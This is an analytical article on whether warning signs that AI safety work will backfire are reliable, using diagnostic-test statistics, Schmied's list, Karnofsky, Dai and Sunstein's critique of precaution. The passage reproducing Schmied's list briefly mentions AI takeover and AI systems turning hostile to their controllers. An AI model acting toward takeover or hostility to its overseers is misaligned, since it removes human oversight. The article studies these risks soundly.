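# False alarms and paralysis: how reliable are warning signs that AI safety work will backfire?

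## What is a sign reversal, and when is a warning about one a false alarm?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence. Its researchers study how to make AI systems do what people want, how to detect dangerous behaviour, and what rules companies and governments should follow. Some of this work may increase the risks it is meant to reduce, and people in the field have proposed warning signs for spotting such cases before anyone acts.

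A *sign reversal* happens when an action meant to reduce a risk increases it instead, compared with what would have happened without the action. "Sign" has its mathematical sense, plus or minus, so it refers to the direction of an effect, which can't be inferred from its size. For example, a commenter on *Have we already lost part 2 reasons for doom* remarked that working with the leading AI companies might reliably enlarge a person's effect on the world without making its sign any easier to predict.

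In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and developers then train the model to produce answers that people rate highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method as a step towards AI systems that do what people want, but it also made chatbots into better products. The work on RLHF would be a sign reversal if those products drew in investment, the investment brought dangerous systems forward by, say, a year, and the gain in safety did not make up for the lost time.

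### The comparison fixes the sign

People dispute whether RLHF research really did reverse, and much of the dispute is about what would have happened without it. Paul Christiano, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, debated this with a critic under his essay *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. The critic guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as some $10 billion of extra investment, and credited most of its success to RLHF. Christiano answered that OpenAI could have trained the chatbot to imitate good written dialogues, with a very similar effect. The critic doubted it. The two came closer once the critic put total AI investment for 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano could accept $10 billion as an increase of 2–5%, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic still thought this $10 billion would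 speed up AI several times as much per dollar as the average AI investment. All of these figures are guesses.

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a more everyday example. A first-year medical student finds an injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid and takes charge, so a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance doesn't. The student did some good compared with nobody helping, but may have done harm compared with the passer-by calling an ambulance.

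The sign also depends on which outcome is measured. RLHF could make today's chatbots less abusive and also hasten the arrival of systems that nobody can control, so its sign may be positive for one outcome and negative for the other. The period matters too. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang". People would underestimate AI systems for longer, and change would come faster and more abruptly once they found out what the systems could do. On that view, avoiding RLHF slows AI over two years but does much less to slow it over ten. A claim that a piece of safety work "backfired" is incomplete without these details.

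A reversal is easy to confuse with two lesser problems. An action that changes nothing is a failure, which wastes time and money but leaves the risk where it was. An action that does some harm but more good has a harmful side effect. Another commenter on Christiano's essay did not allow for this second case, arguing that the RLHF work was neutral if others would have done it anyway and net negative if they would not, because of its effect on AI capabilities. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, or differently, has effects even if others would have done it eventually, and that a negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". The second reply is surely right as a matter of logic, whatever one thinks of RLHF. Nearly everything worth doing has some harmful effect, so pointing to a harm does not establish a reversal.

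For the same reason, "accidental harm" is too broad to be a synonym. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Accidental harm* defines it as harm from unforeseen effects of attempts to do good. This definition includes harmful side effects as well as reversals, and it excludes reversals that someone foresaw.

### Why people want warning signs

A *warning sign* is a feature that people can see before an action and take as evidence that a sign reversal is coming. To *flag* an action is to judge that it shows a warning sign. A flagged action may not be harmful, just as a patient who tests positive may not be ill.

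People usually find out whether something works by trying it, but in AI safety the results may take years to arrive, and the worst of them would leave nobody able to learn from the mistake. 80,000 Hours expects unintended harm to cluster in fields with poor feedback, no expert consensus and sensitive information, and names strategy and policy for transformative AI as perhaps the riskiest area it recommends. Some steps are also hard to reverse. Notes on dangerous information collected by Nonlinear, an incubator for projects concerned with the long-term future, include the point that disclosing a secret is much easier than making it secret again. Anyone considering a step like that has good reason to want evidence in advance, even if it is weak.

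One feature that AI safety writers look for is a *capabilities externality*, a side effect of safety work that makes AI systems more powerful or speeds their development. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) explained that a researcher can raise a model's score on a safety measure either by improving that score alone or by making the whole model more capable. In one of their examples, a model can become more truthful by being more honest, by being better calibrated (more accurate about its own uncertainty) or by getting more answers right. The last of these is a general capability. They wrote that added capability can help or harm safety, so a capabilities externality is a reason to look harder at the total effect of the work, but it doesn't show whether that effect is good or bad.

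An *infohazard*, or information hazard, is true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Information Hazards* (2011) as the risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of such information. Some AI safety writers say "exfohazard" when the harm falls on people other than the one who learns the information. Bostrom thought that even studying a danger could do more harm than good, because people with a good idea are tempted to share it, but he hoped that such studies reduce risk on balance. According to Nonlinear's notes, information can be an infohazard even if it has harmed nobody and may never do so.

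Since these labels describe what could happen, people will sometimes apply them to actions that turn out well. A *false alarm*, or false positive, is a flagged action that did not reverse, or would not have reversed had it gone ahead. The definition has to cover what would have happened because people often drop an action after a warning, which leaves no outcome to inspect. A *missed reversal*, or false negative, is an action that reversed but that no one had flagged.

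A reasonable warning can still be a false alarm. If someone correctly judges that each of ten actions has a 30% chance of reversing and flags them all, about seven of the flags will be false alarms. Some reversals are also missed through no one's fault. Whether an action counts as a sign reversal depends on its results, so the definition includes cases in which a person made the best decision available and was unlucky. No feature visible beforehand could identify these cases, which 80,000 Hours deliberately sets aside.

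### Counting hits and false alarms

Doctors assess a diagnostic test by sorting patients according to whether they tested positive and whether they had the disease. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) explains this method for eye specialists, and the method applies to warning signs with little change. In an invented example, 20 of 100 actions meant to make AI safer reverse, and a warning sign flags 18 of those 20 and 48 of the other 80.

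| | Reversed | Did not reverse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 (hits) | 48 (false alarms) | 66 |
| Not flagged | 2 (missed reversals) | 32 (rightly left alone) | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The *hit rate*, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of reversals that the sign flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of non-reversing actions that the sign flags, here 48 of 80, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that reverse, here 18 of 66, or 27%. The *base rate* is the share of all actions that reverse, flagged or not, here 20 of 100, or 20%.

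A flagged action has a 73% chance of being fine, even though the sign catches 90% of reversals. Someone who hears only the 90% figure will probably take a flag as strong evidence of danger. But that figure is the share of reversed actions that had the sign, and a person deciding whether to go ahead needs to know how often flagged actions reverse.

Weather forecasters use some of the same words differently. Their "false alarm rate" is the share of warnings that come to nothing. According to *False alarms and close calls*, it was 76% for American tornado warnings in 2003. The equivalent in the invented example is 48 of 66, or 73%, not the 60% in the paragraph above.

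Precision also depends heavily on the base rate of reversals. If only 5% of actions reverse, the same sign, which flags 90% of actions that reverse and 60% of those that don't, has a precision of about 7%. If half the actions reverse, its precision is 60%. *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?* (2021) makes a similar point about medical research, where true hypotheses are rare in a poorly understood field such as Alzheimer's disease and likely more common in haemophilia, whose causes are well known. A warning sign's precision therefore means little without a description of the actions used to calculate it.

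Using the table requires sorting actions into its columns. *Quotes*, a collection of remarks on backfire in AI safety, includes its compiler's doubt that anyone can weigh the good and bad effects of such work precisely enough to call it positive or negative in expectation without an arbitrary judgement. If that is true of most actions, a hit rate calculated from the rest covers only the easy cases. But anyone who cannot tell which actions reversed also cannot know that a warning sign predicts reversals.

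### How much a flag should change anyone's mind

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of a flag as evidence. It is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate:

likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

A flag is 1.5 times as common among actions that reverse as among actions that don't. Before checking for the sign, the odds of a reversal are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, so the flag raises the probability of a reversal from 20% to 27% (0.375 divided by 1.375), the same precision as before. On the scale that Parikh and colleagues give for medical tests, a ratio between 1 and 2 indicates a "minimal" increase, and only a ratio above 10 indicates a large one.

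In this example, the absence of a flag is better evidence than its presence. Only 2 of the 34 unflagged actions (6%) reverse, so a person who looks for the sign and doesn't find it can cut the estimated risk by more than two thirds. A sign this broad is mainly useful for identifying actions that are unlikely to reverse, though people tend to bring it up to object to actions.

Low precision does not by itself make a sign weak. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a page from an Australian weather research body, describes a set of tornado forecasts from 1884. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, a precision of 28%. But tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, fewer than 2%. He correctly forecast 55% of them and raised a false alarm in under 3% of the cases without one, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. His warning raised the chance of a tornado from 2% to 28%,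 while the invented warning sign reaches nearly the same figure from a starting point of 20%.

Finley's record also shows that an uninformative rule can score well on a badly chosen measure. His forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

The corresponding empty rule for backfire is to flag everything. Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so its likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and a flag leaves the odds unchanged. In the invented example, the chance of a reversal is 20% both before and after the flag. A list of past disasters that all showed a certain warning sign is poor support for the sign, because a rule that flags everything would also have flagged every one of them. Nonlinear's notes quote a similar complaint about the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress information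 spreads it further. The complaint is that writers keep returning to the same ten or so examples, so "we can see the numerator, but not the denominator".

A sign that flags almost everything also has this problem. The hit rate cannot exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate. If a sign flags 90% of the actions that would have turned out fine, its ratio is at most 1.11, so a flag raises a 20% risk to at most 22%.

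## Do common warning signs flag almost every AI safety action?

Most warning signs in AI safety writing describe something that *could* go wrong, and something could go wrong with almost any plan. If people use these signs as yes-or-no tests, they may flag nearly everything.

Elias Schmied (2026), in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative*, gathered many of these worries in one place. He knew of no good list of the ways AI safety as a whole could do harm, so he posted one on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2026. It has eight items:

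- Policy work could backfire in many ways. Bad regulation could make things worse, and so could conflict between great powers or political polarisation over AI. Centralising power makes authoritarian rule likelier, and spreading it makes misuse likelier. Technical work can affect all of this too.
- Activism could turn people against the cause.
- A takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and many safety efforts make the human kind relatively more likely.
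- Attempts to control AI systems could make those systems hostile to the people controlling them.
- AI systems may themselves matter morally. That would lower the value of preventing human extinction and raise the possible harm from controlling AI.
- Misleading or weak work could create a false sense of security, or help companies look safer than they are ("safety-washing").
- As the field grows and becomes more professional, it could lose integrity and good habits of thought.
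- Safety work could speed up AI through capabilities externalities, whether from the research itself or from the people, money and attention it attracts. AI safety activity contributed, to varying extents, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Schmied left out five other items because he found them implausible as major factors. One was that safety work slows down only the careful companies, which he thought was partly outdated because Anthropic had taken the lead. Another was that stories of AI doom in training data teach models to behave badly. He doubted this because the data contain so much else and later training pushes models away from imitating that data. The other three were lost credibility if predictions of doom fail, doubts about whether the long-run future will be good at all, and speculative effects on agents elsewhere or on whoever might be running our world as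 a simulation.

Several of the thirteen items are opposites, so a plan can be faulted for either centralising power or spreading it. Researchers may create false security by reporting good news or be crying wolf when they report bad news. The item about human takeover even counts against work that succeeds, since much of the field is trying to keep AI systems under human control. Anyone who turned all thirteen into yes-or-no questions would struggle to find a plan that passed.

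Schmied did not propose using the list that way. He put the chance that AI safety has been net positive so far at "maybe 60%", and added that he could easily change his mind. He worried that people in the field sound overconfident, which could bias them towards action. That is a sensible reason to list what could go wrong, but readers who treat each item as a reason to stop will be biased towards inaction.

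Within about two weeks, commenters had added roughly half a dozen more dangers to the list, including that people frightened by arguments about AI risk might turn to violence and that the field might pass its mistaken habits of reasoning on to future AI systems. Schmied doubted most of these, but someone who wants a complete checklist has no obvious point at which to stop adding dangers.

### Karnofsky's odds

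Schmied opened his post with a remark by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and now works at Anthropic. The remark comes from *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview published in October 2025. Karnofsky argued that most things that touch policy will either centralise power or spread it, and that either could turn out badly. Most work in AI affects policy somehow. Even alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, does so because politicians will respond to how solvable the problem looks and to what solutions researchers offer. He therefore gave work that touches policy a chance "approaching 50%" of being negative.

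The disagreement about power is real. In interviews excerpted in *Quotes*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained that some people worried about AI prefer to have few developers because a small number can coordinate more easily and are easier for governments to regulate. But if those developers succeed, a very powerful technology will be in very few hands. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, noted that well-informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Suppose a policy cuts that risk by a tenth but adds one percentage point to the risk that a small group seizes power. For someone who starts at 50%, the policy removes five points of risk and adds one, while for someone who starts at 0.1%, it removes a hundredth of a point and adds one. If the two catastrophes are equally bad, the first person should support the policy and the second should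 regard it as a sign reversal.

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone on a well-defined project could be 60% confident of doing good, or whether the odds were more like 51/49. Karnofsky answered, "I tend to think it's worse than 51/49", and added that the more we learn, the closer the figure will get to "50+ε%", or just above half. So he still thought the work was slightly more likely to help than to harm. He was judging it by its effects on humanity over billions of years, and he found 60/40 more reasonable for people who hope to affect something smaller. He thought that bed nets against malaria would also come out very close to 50/50 if one counted their effects on all future generations.

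This last point limits how useful his argument is as a warning. It gives a high base rate for nearly everything a person might do with the far future in mind, so a funder can't use it to decide which of two projects to drop.

Karnofsky works on AI anyway because of the stakes. Near the end of the interview he told 80,000 Hours that the odds may be 51/49, but on "maybe the most important thing that will ever happen to humanity". If a project's good and bad outcomes are equally large, a 51/49 bet has an expected value of 2% of its stakes (0.51 minus 0.49). A project with a 95% chance of helping and a 5% chance of harming has an expected value of 90% of its stakes. The AI project is the better bet only if its stakes are more than 45 times as large, or more than 450 times as large if its chance of helping is 50.1%. The comparison therefore depends heavily on the size of Karnofsky's ε, and it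 is hard to see how anyone could estimate a probability to a tenth of a percentage point. He seems aware of this. He called AI probably the most important thing to work on, but not "by orders and orders of magnitude", because of the uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms.

Wiblin also objected that doubling *all* safety work would surely have better odds than 51/49. Karnofsky agreed, because noise averages out over many projects. If projects were independent and equal in size, and each had a 51% chance of helping, the helpful ones would outnumber the harmful ones about 73% of the time with 1,000 projects and 98% of the time with 10,000. But one law or one mistaken idea can push many projects in the same direction, and then adding more projects improves the odds much less. Still, someone can consistently give the whole field decent odds, as Schmied does, and give any one person's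 contribution odds close to even.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025), Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, suggested a warning sign that would flag only part of the field. Dai calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and "illegible" if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system while a problem they understand looks unsolved, so solving it removes a reason to wait. Powerful AI then arrives sooner, which leaves less time to solve the illegible problems, which weren't delaying its release. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value (the average of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities).

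One of Dai's legible problems is stopping a model from helping terrorists build biological weapons. He at first gave no examples of illegible problems because he expected most readers to dismiss them as unreal. After many requests, he posted a list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*. He thinks explaining an illegible problem to leaders is almost as good as solving it. But once they understand it, working on a solution may become harmful if other illegible problems remain. A research project could therefore start to show this warning sign even if the research hasn't changed.

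The objection about "good things" came from John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who partly agreed with Dai. Wentworth thought that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, and his main example was RLHF. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes how this could happen by comparing RLHF to a software executive's attempt to reduce error messages. The developers respond by writing programs that fail silently, so fewer errors are reported, but customers are no better off and the hidden failures don't get fixed. RLHF similarly rewards a model for answers that look good to a person.

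Wentworth distrusted the part of Dai's argument that depends on other people's reactions. It fits a pattern in which someone concedes that a change is good in itself, predicts that people will respond to it badly, and concludes that nobody should make the change. Wentworth wrote that the standard reply is "good things are good", though he did not necessarily endorse it. Dai answered that the case against AI capabilities research looks very similar. Wentworth replied that capabilities research builds a dangerous thing directly, whatever other people decide. But Dai pointed out that a more capable system does damage only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. Capabilities researchers could also say that good things are good and trust others to handle safety.

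Dai seems right that the pattern alone can't refute an argument, because most people who worry about AI accept at least one argument with that pattern. But an argument that depends on other people's reactions can fail in more ways, so Wentworth's suspicion is a fair reason to assign it a lower probability. His suspicion is a kind of warning sign for arguments instead of actions, and it can also produce false alarms.

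Other commenters disputed Dai's premise that leaders would hold back. One called it "the halt assumption" and pointed to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after an incident in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Another commenter expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if someone had shown them a 20% chance of catastrophe. A third discussed the move that had prompted Dai's post: the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on the document that sets out how its models should behave. This commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down over a poor document, so Carlsmith's absence would make the document worse without delaying dangerous AI.

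Dai replied to one such doubt by narrowing the claim from "legible safety problems" to safety problems "that are actually likely to gate deployment", for which the conclusion would hold. This version is more convincing, and it doesn't depend on leaders holding back often. It is also harder to apply, because a researcher has to know which unsolved problems would delay a company's deployment, and outsiders rarely do.

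The narrower claim still doesn't answer Christiano's reason for working on RLHF. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before implementing basic solutions. Dai anticipated this and asked whether even less legible problems might be safer to work on. Another commenter noted that work on a legible problem may also slow deployment. If researchers keep finding that defences against misuse fail, their papers are a reason for caution. Dai's warning sign would have to distinguish papers that solve a problem from papers that show it is still unsolved.

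One commenter argued that Dai's reasoning, taken to its limit, implies that every advance in alignment is bad, because making a problem legible puts it at "grave risk of being solved" and every advance in alignment has some implications for capabilities. The commenter meant this as a sign that Dai was being too paranoid. It isn't a fair summary of Dai's view, but it shows how easily a warning sign meant for part of the field can be applied to all of it. Another reader said Dai's post made them care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from AI, which is a loss if the warning was a false alarm.

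### Eight signs and eight actions

Schmied's list and Dai's argument convert easily into eight yes-or-no signs:

- Power: could the action centralise power or spread it?
- Backlash: could it turn people against AI safety?
- False comfort: could it make AI look safer than it is?
- Speed: could it make AI more powerful or bring it sooner?
- Human misuse: could it help the wrong people to control powerful AI?
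- AI interests: could it harm AI systems that matter morally, or make them hostile?
- Culture: could it weaken integrity or careful thinking in the field?
- Release: could it remove a problem that is holding up deployment?

The table applies these warning signs to eight kinds of action. The exercise and its answers are the author's own, not those of the writers discussed here. A "yes" means only that someone could describe a believable way the action would cause the harm, which is the standard most informal warnings meet.

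| Action | Power | Backlash | False comfort | Speed | Human misuse | AI interests | Culture | Release | Yeses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing an interpretability paper | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 6 |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| Campaigning for regulation | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | 6 |
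| Campaigning for a pause | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | 3 |
| Training new researchers | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | 3 |
| Joining an AI company to work on safety | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 7 |
| Keeping results private | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes | no | 4 |
| Doing nothing | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | 2 |

Every action shows at least two signs. The power column is "yes" for every action, which is another form of Karnofsky's argument, and a sign that is always present has a likelihood ratio of 1. Removing it doesn't help much, because every action still shows at least one of the other seven signs.

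Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a model, gets a "yes" for speed because Schmied reports that people today worry it speeds up AI. Whether published interpretability work has actually done so is a separate question, and disputed. Tests for dangerous capabilities get a "yes" for release because a company may treat a passed test as permission to go ahead. Both campaigns get one for speed because drawing attention to how powerful AI could become may attract investors as well as regulators. Keeping results private limits knowledge to a few people and leaves nobody else to correct their mistakes. Doing nothing leaves power with whoever is already ahead, and the silence of worried experts may reassure the public.

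Another person could reasonably change a dozen of these cells, but the overall result probably wouldn't change, because the standard for a "yes" is low and there are eight chances to meet it. Similarly, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including inaction.

The totals should not be used as a ranking. Joining an AI company has the most yeses, and some critics would say it deserves them. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Schmied's post, thought the most serious danger on the list was safety-washing by companies such as Anthropic. A commenter on *Problems I've tried to legibilize* thought that alignment work at AI companies is, with exceptions, almost by definition work on legible problems. Karnofsky, speaking to 80,000 Hours, defended joining a leading company because it can develop cheap safety measures for its rivals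 to copy and can learn things about advanced AI that outsiders can't. He has a personal stake, since his wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic. Counting yeses leaves out benefits like these, if they are real, and gives a remote danger the same weight as a likely one. It also favours doing nothing, because the list covers the ways safety work can go wrong and has few entries for what happens when nobody does it.

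### Why a longer checklist raises more false alarms

Even fairly good signs produce this result when there are enough of them. Suppose each sign flags a share *f* of the harmless actions, meaning those that would not reverse, and the signs are independent, so that showing one makes an action neither more nor less likely to show another. A harmless action gets past one sign with probability 1 − *f*, and past all *n* signs with probability (1 − *f*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The share of harmless actions that show at least one sign is therefore:

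1 − (1 − f)^n

If a checklist has eight independent signs, each with a 30% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one flags a harmless action is 1 − 0.7^8, or 94%. At 10% each, the chance is still 57%. With thirteen signs, as many as Schmied's main and rejected items together, it rises to 75%. For an eight-sign checklist to flag no more than a tenth of harmless actions, each sign can have a false-alarm rate of only about 1.3%. No one has shown that any warning sign for AI safety work has a rate that low.

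Real signs are not independent. If the same actions tend to show several signs together, the false alarms overlap and fewer harmless actions get flagged. Suppose half of all harmless actions are prominent and show each sign 50% of the time, while the other half are obscure and show each sign 10% of the time, with the signs independent within each group. Each sign still has a 30% false-alarm rate, but the share of harmless actions showing at least one of the eight falls from 94% to 78%. If the signs always appeared together, the share would be 30%, and seven of the eight would be redundant. In the table, false comfort and release both depend on people believing that a problem is solved, so a yes for both may reflect a single danger.

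False alarms are even more common when warning signs are opposites. Suppose one sign is that an action centralises power, another is that it spreads power, and each flags half of all harmless actions. If the signs were independent, together they would flag 75%. But an action that doesn't centralise power may well spread it, and if every action does one or the other, the two signs together flag 100%.

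Part of the problem is that a single warning sign is enough to flag an action. Suppose that 20% of actions reverse, and that each of eight independent signs flags 60% of the actions that reverse and 30% of those that don't. Nearly every action that reverses will show at least one sign, but so will 94% of those that don't, so a flag raises the estimated risk only from 20% to 21%. Requiring at least four signs would flag only 19% of the actions that don't reverse, and a flag would then raise the estimated risk to 52%. However, this rule would miss 17% of reversals.

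The exact number of signs is more informative still. Under the same assumptions, an action that shows five of the eight signs has a 60% chance of reversing. An action that shows exactly three has an 11% chance, which is lower than the 20% assumed before counting signs, because actions that reverse usually show more. Someone who lists three warning signs to argue against a project may therefore be giving weak evidence for it. These figures depend on invented rates and on the signs being independent. If the signs overlap, the count is less informative.

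Counting warning signs still treats all harms as equal, so it helps to weigh each harm by its likelihood and size. Take two invented projects, each with an expected benefit of 10 units. The first shows six signs and the second shows one, so a checklist that counts signs would stop the first project before the second. Each sign in the first project stands for a 5% chance of a harm of 10 units, so the expected harm is 6 × 0.05 × 10 = 3 units and the project has a net gain of 7. The single sign in the second stands for a 40% chance of a harm of 50 units, so the expected harm is 20 units and the project has a net loss of 10.

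Grading can also make the signs more selective. Schmied did this informally when he moved five items to a footnote because they were implausible. If each sign required some evidence of a likely and substantial harm, and this cut its false-alarm rate from 30% to 2%, eight independent signs would flag 15% of harmless actions instead of 94%. The stricter standard would also miss some reversals, particularly those that happen in ways nobody thought likely.

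The grades will mostly be guesses, and people who want a project to go ahead may guess low. But others can dispute a guess that a harm has a 5% chance, which they can almost never do with a claim that it *could* happen. Christiano and his critic came closer to agreeing about ChatGPT once they had put numbers on their claims.

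## Does a rule that objects to everything cause inaction, or give no guidance?

Environmental lawyers have argued for decades about the precautionary principle, a rule that seems to object to everything. It holds, roughly, that people should avoid steps that create a risk of harm until there is clear evidence that the steps are safe. Cass Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002) criticised a strong version, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. The risk needs only some minimal scientific plausibility. The standard for a "yes" in the table of eight actions above is similar, since a believable story about harm was enough.

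One of Sunstein's examples is the Clinton administration's plan to cut the limit on arsenic in American drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. In the worst case, the old limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, so the principle seems to require the new one. But the Environmental Protection Agency worried that higher water bills would lead people to use private wells, which contain a lot of arsenic. The new limit would also cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives. Spending that much could itself cause deaths, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cited estimates of one extra death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million that a regulation costs. At those rates, $200 million would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths. If the new limit saves 100 lives, it prevents more deaths than the spending causes at all three rates, but if it saves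 only six, the spending causes more deaths than the limit prevents at two of them, which is a sign reversal.

Sunstein did not endorse any of these figures. His argument depends only on their being possible, because the strong principle requires regulators to act on possible risks. It therefore forbids the new limit, the old limit and everything in between. In *Precautions & nature*, Sunstein (2008) wrote that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates".

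### Paralysis and lack of direction

Sunstein called the principle paralysing, but he also wrote that it "leads in no direction at all", which is a different complaint. A rule that forbids every option also forbids doing nothing, so taken literally it can't recommend inaction. It causes inaction only when people apply it to new steps and forget to apply it to doing nothing. In the table of eight actions, doing nothing showed two warning signs, but a committee that reviews only proposals would never check for them.

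People often do leave options out. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* traces this to habits of thought that psychologists have documented. People mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they give more weight to the harm a new drug might do than to the cures they would miss without it. They tend to think of nature as safe. They worry about risks that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and forget duller ones, such as heat waves. They focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is, and they overlook the side effects of their own precautions. When a sniper was shooting people around Washington in October 2002, some residents took precautions that involved extra driving, which probably made them less safe.

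So the strong principle does guide people in practice, but the guidance depends on which risks they happen to notice. The same could easily happen with warning signs in AI safety. It is easier to picture someone misusing a published result than to picture a discovery that nobody made because the result was never published.

### Do weaker versions escape?

Defenders of the precautionary principle can reply that Sunstein picked its least sensible version. The 1992 Rio Declaration applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and says governments should not use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to put off cost-effective measures against them. When the European Commission adopted the principle in 2000, its guidelines added that protective measures should be proportionate and consistent with measures in similar cases, and that officials should examine the costs and benefits of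 both acting and not acting.

Sunstein called the weak versions unobjectionable and set them aside. The Rio wording can't paralyse anyone, because it only removes one excuse for delay. But it is little help to a government that faces serious dangers on both sides. In another of Sunstein's examples, a country bans nuclear power because of the chance of a catastrophe, burns more coal instead, and adds to global warming. Both dangers are serious and may be irreversible.

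AI safety has the same difficulty. Limiting the rule to serious or irreversible harm would exclude petty objections, such as that a paper might embarrass its funder. Most of the dangers on Schmied's list would still count, since each could end in a catastrophe if things went badly enough. Losing a year of safety research can be just as irreversible as publishing a method, if dangerous systems arrive in the meantime.

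The Commission's requirements escape Sunstein's objection because they make officials consider both costs and benefits. But then the comparison between them decides the matter, and it is no longer clear what the word "precaution" adds. Sunstein made much the same point about global warming. Someone who argues that warming is a far greater danger than the cost of cutting emissions has a good argument, but it depends on weighing the two.

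Precaution could still be useful as a counterweight to bias. If officials habitually neglect distant risks, a rule that leans the other way may improve their decisions, and Sunstein granted that this is sometimes plausible. But he worried that officials may also neglect the people whom precaution would harm, such as poor people who would gain from cheaper genetically modified food. Schmied's concern about a bias towards action is a similar reason for a counterweight in AI safety. Without at least a rough idea of how large that bias is, though, the field could easily overcorrect and become too timid.

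### The Paralysis Argument

Sunstein treats inaction as a choice like any other. Many people don't. They think that killing someone is worse than letting someone die, and for them a rule against risking harm really may favour doing nothing. The philosophers MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, worked out how far this thought leads. Their target was non-consequentialism, the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. The argument has seven premises:

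1. Almost everything a person does has a huge number of unforeseeable effects. A drive to the supermarket delays other drivers by a moment, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Everything that child goes on to do, including causing or preventing car accidents, traces back to the drive.
2. There is no more reason to expect these effects to be harmful than to expect them to be good, and no more reason to expect harm from going out than from staying in.
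3. The reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing an equal harm.
4. The reasons against doing harm are also stronger than the reasons to do an equal amount of good.
5. The reasons to help someone are no stronger than the reasons to let someone else help them.
6. A person who is unsure of the outcome should choose the option that scores best on average, once the score includes these moral weights.
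7. The unforeseeable effects of an action matter far more in total than the foreseeable ones.

It follows that people should do as little as possible. If they stay home, they will only have allowed the harm that still happens to strangers in the future.

MacAskill and Mogensen supported this with an invented case. A sealed box contains magic dice. Anyone who shakes the box gets a dollar, and depending on the roll, the dice either save a life or kill someone. Most non-consequentialists would say nobody should shake the box, because the chance of saving a life doesn't make up for the chance of killing. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much the same, with groceries in place of the dollar.

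The argument for paralysis needs the belief that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and not just the belief that harms matter more than benefits. Suppose that a harm someone does counts as −2, a harm they merely allow counts as −1, and any benefit counts as +1. Whether they drive or stay at home, 1,000 strangers will suffer some harm and 1,000 will gain. Driving scores −2,000 + 1,000 = −1,000 and staying at home scores −1,000 + 1,000 = 0, a difference that the groceries can't make up. But if a harm done counts the same as a harm allowed, the two options score the same and the groceries make driving better. This holds even if all harms count double, because both options then score −1,000.

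The argument fails without the fifth premise. If benefits that people actively provide also counted double, driving would score −2,000 + 2,000 = 0, the same as staying at home. MacAskill and Mogensen rejected that idea with another case. Most people think it wrong to run over one person on the way to rescuing five, so a harm done must weigh more than five harms allowed. If benefits worked the same way, someone with a single dose of a drug should use it to save one person rather than let a colleague use it to save five, which is plainly wrong.

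They did not want anyone to sit still. They offered the argument as a reason to think that something in ordinary non-consequentialism is mistaken.

### Ways out of the Paralysis Argument

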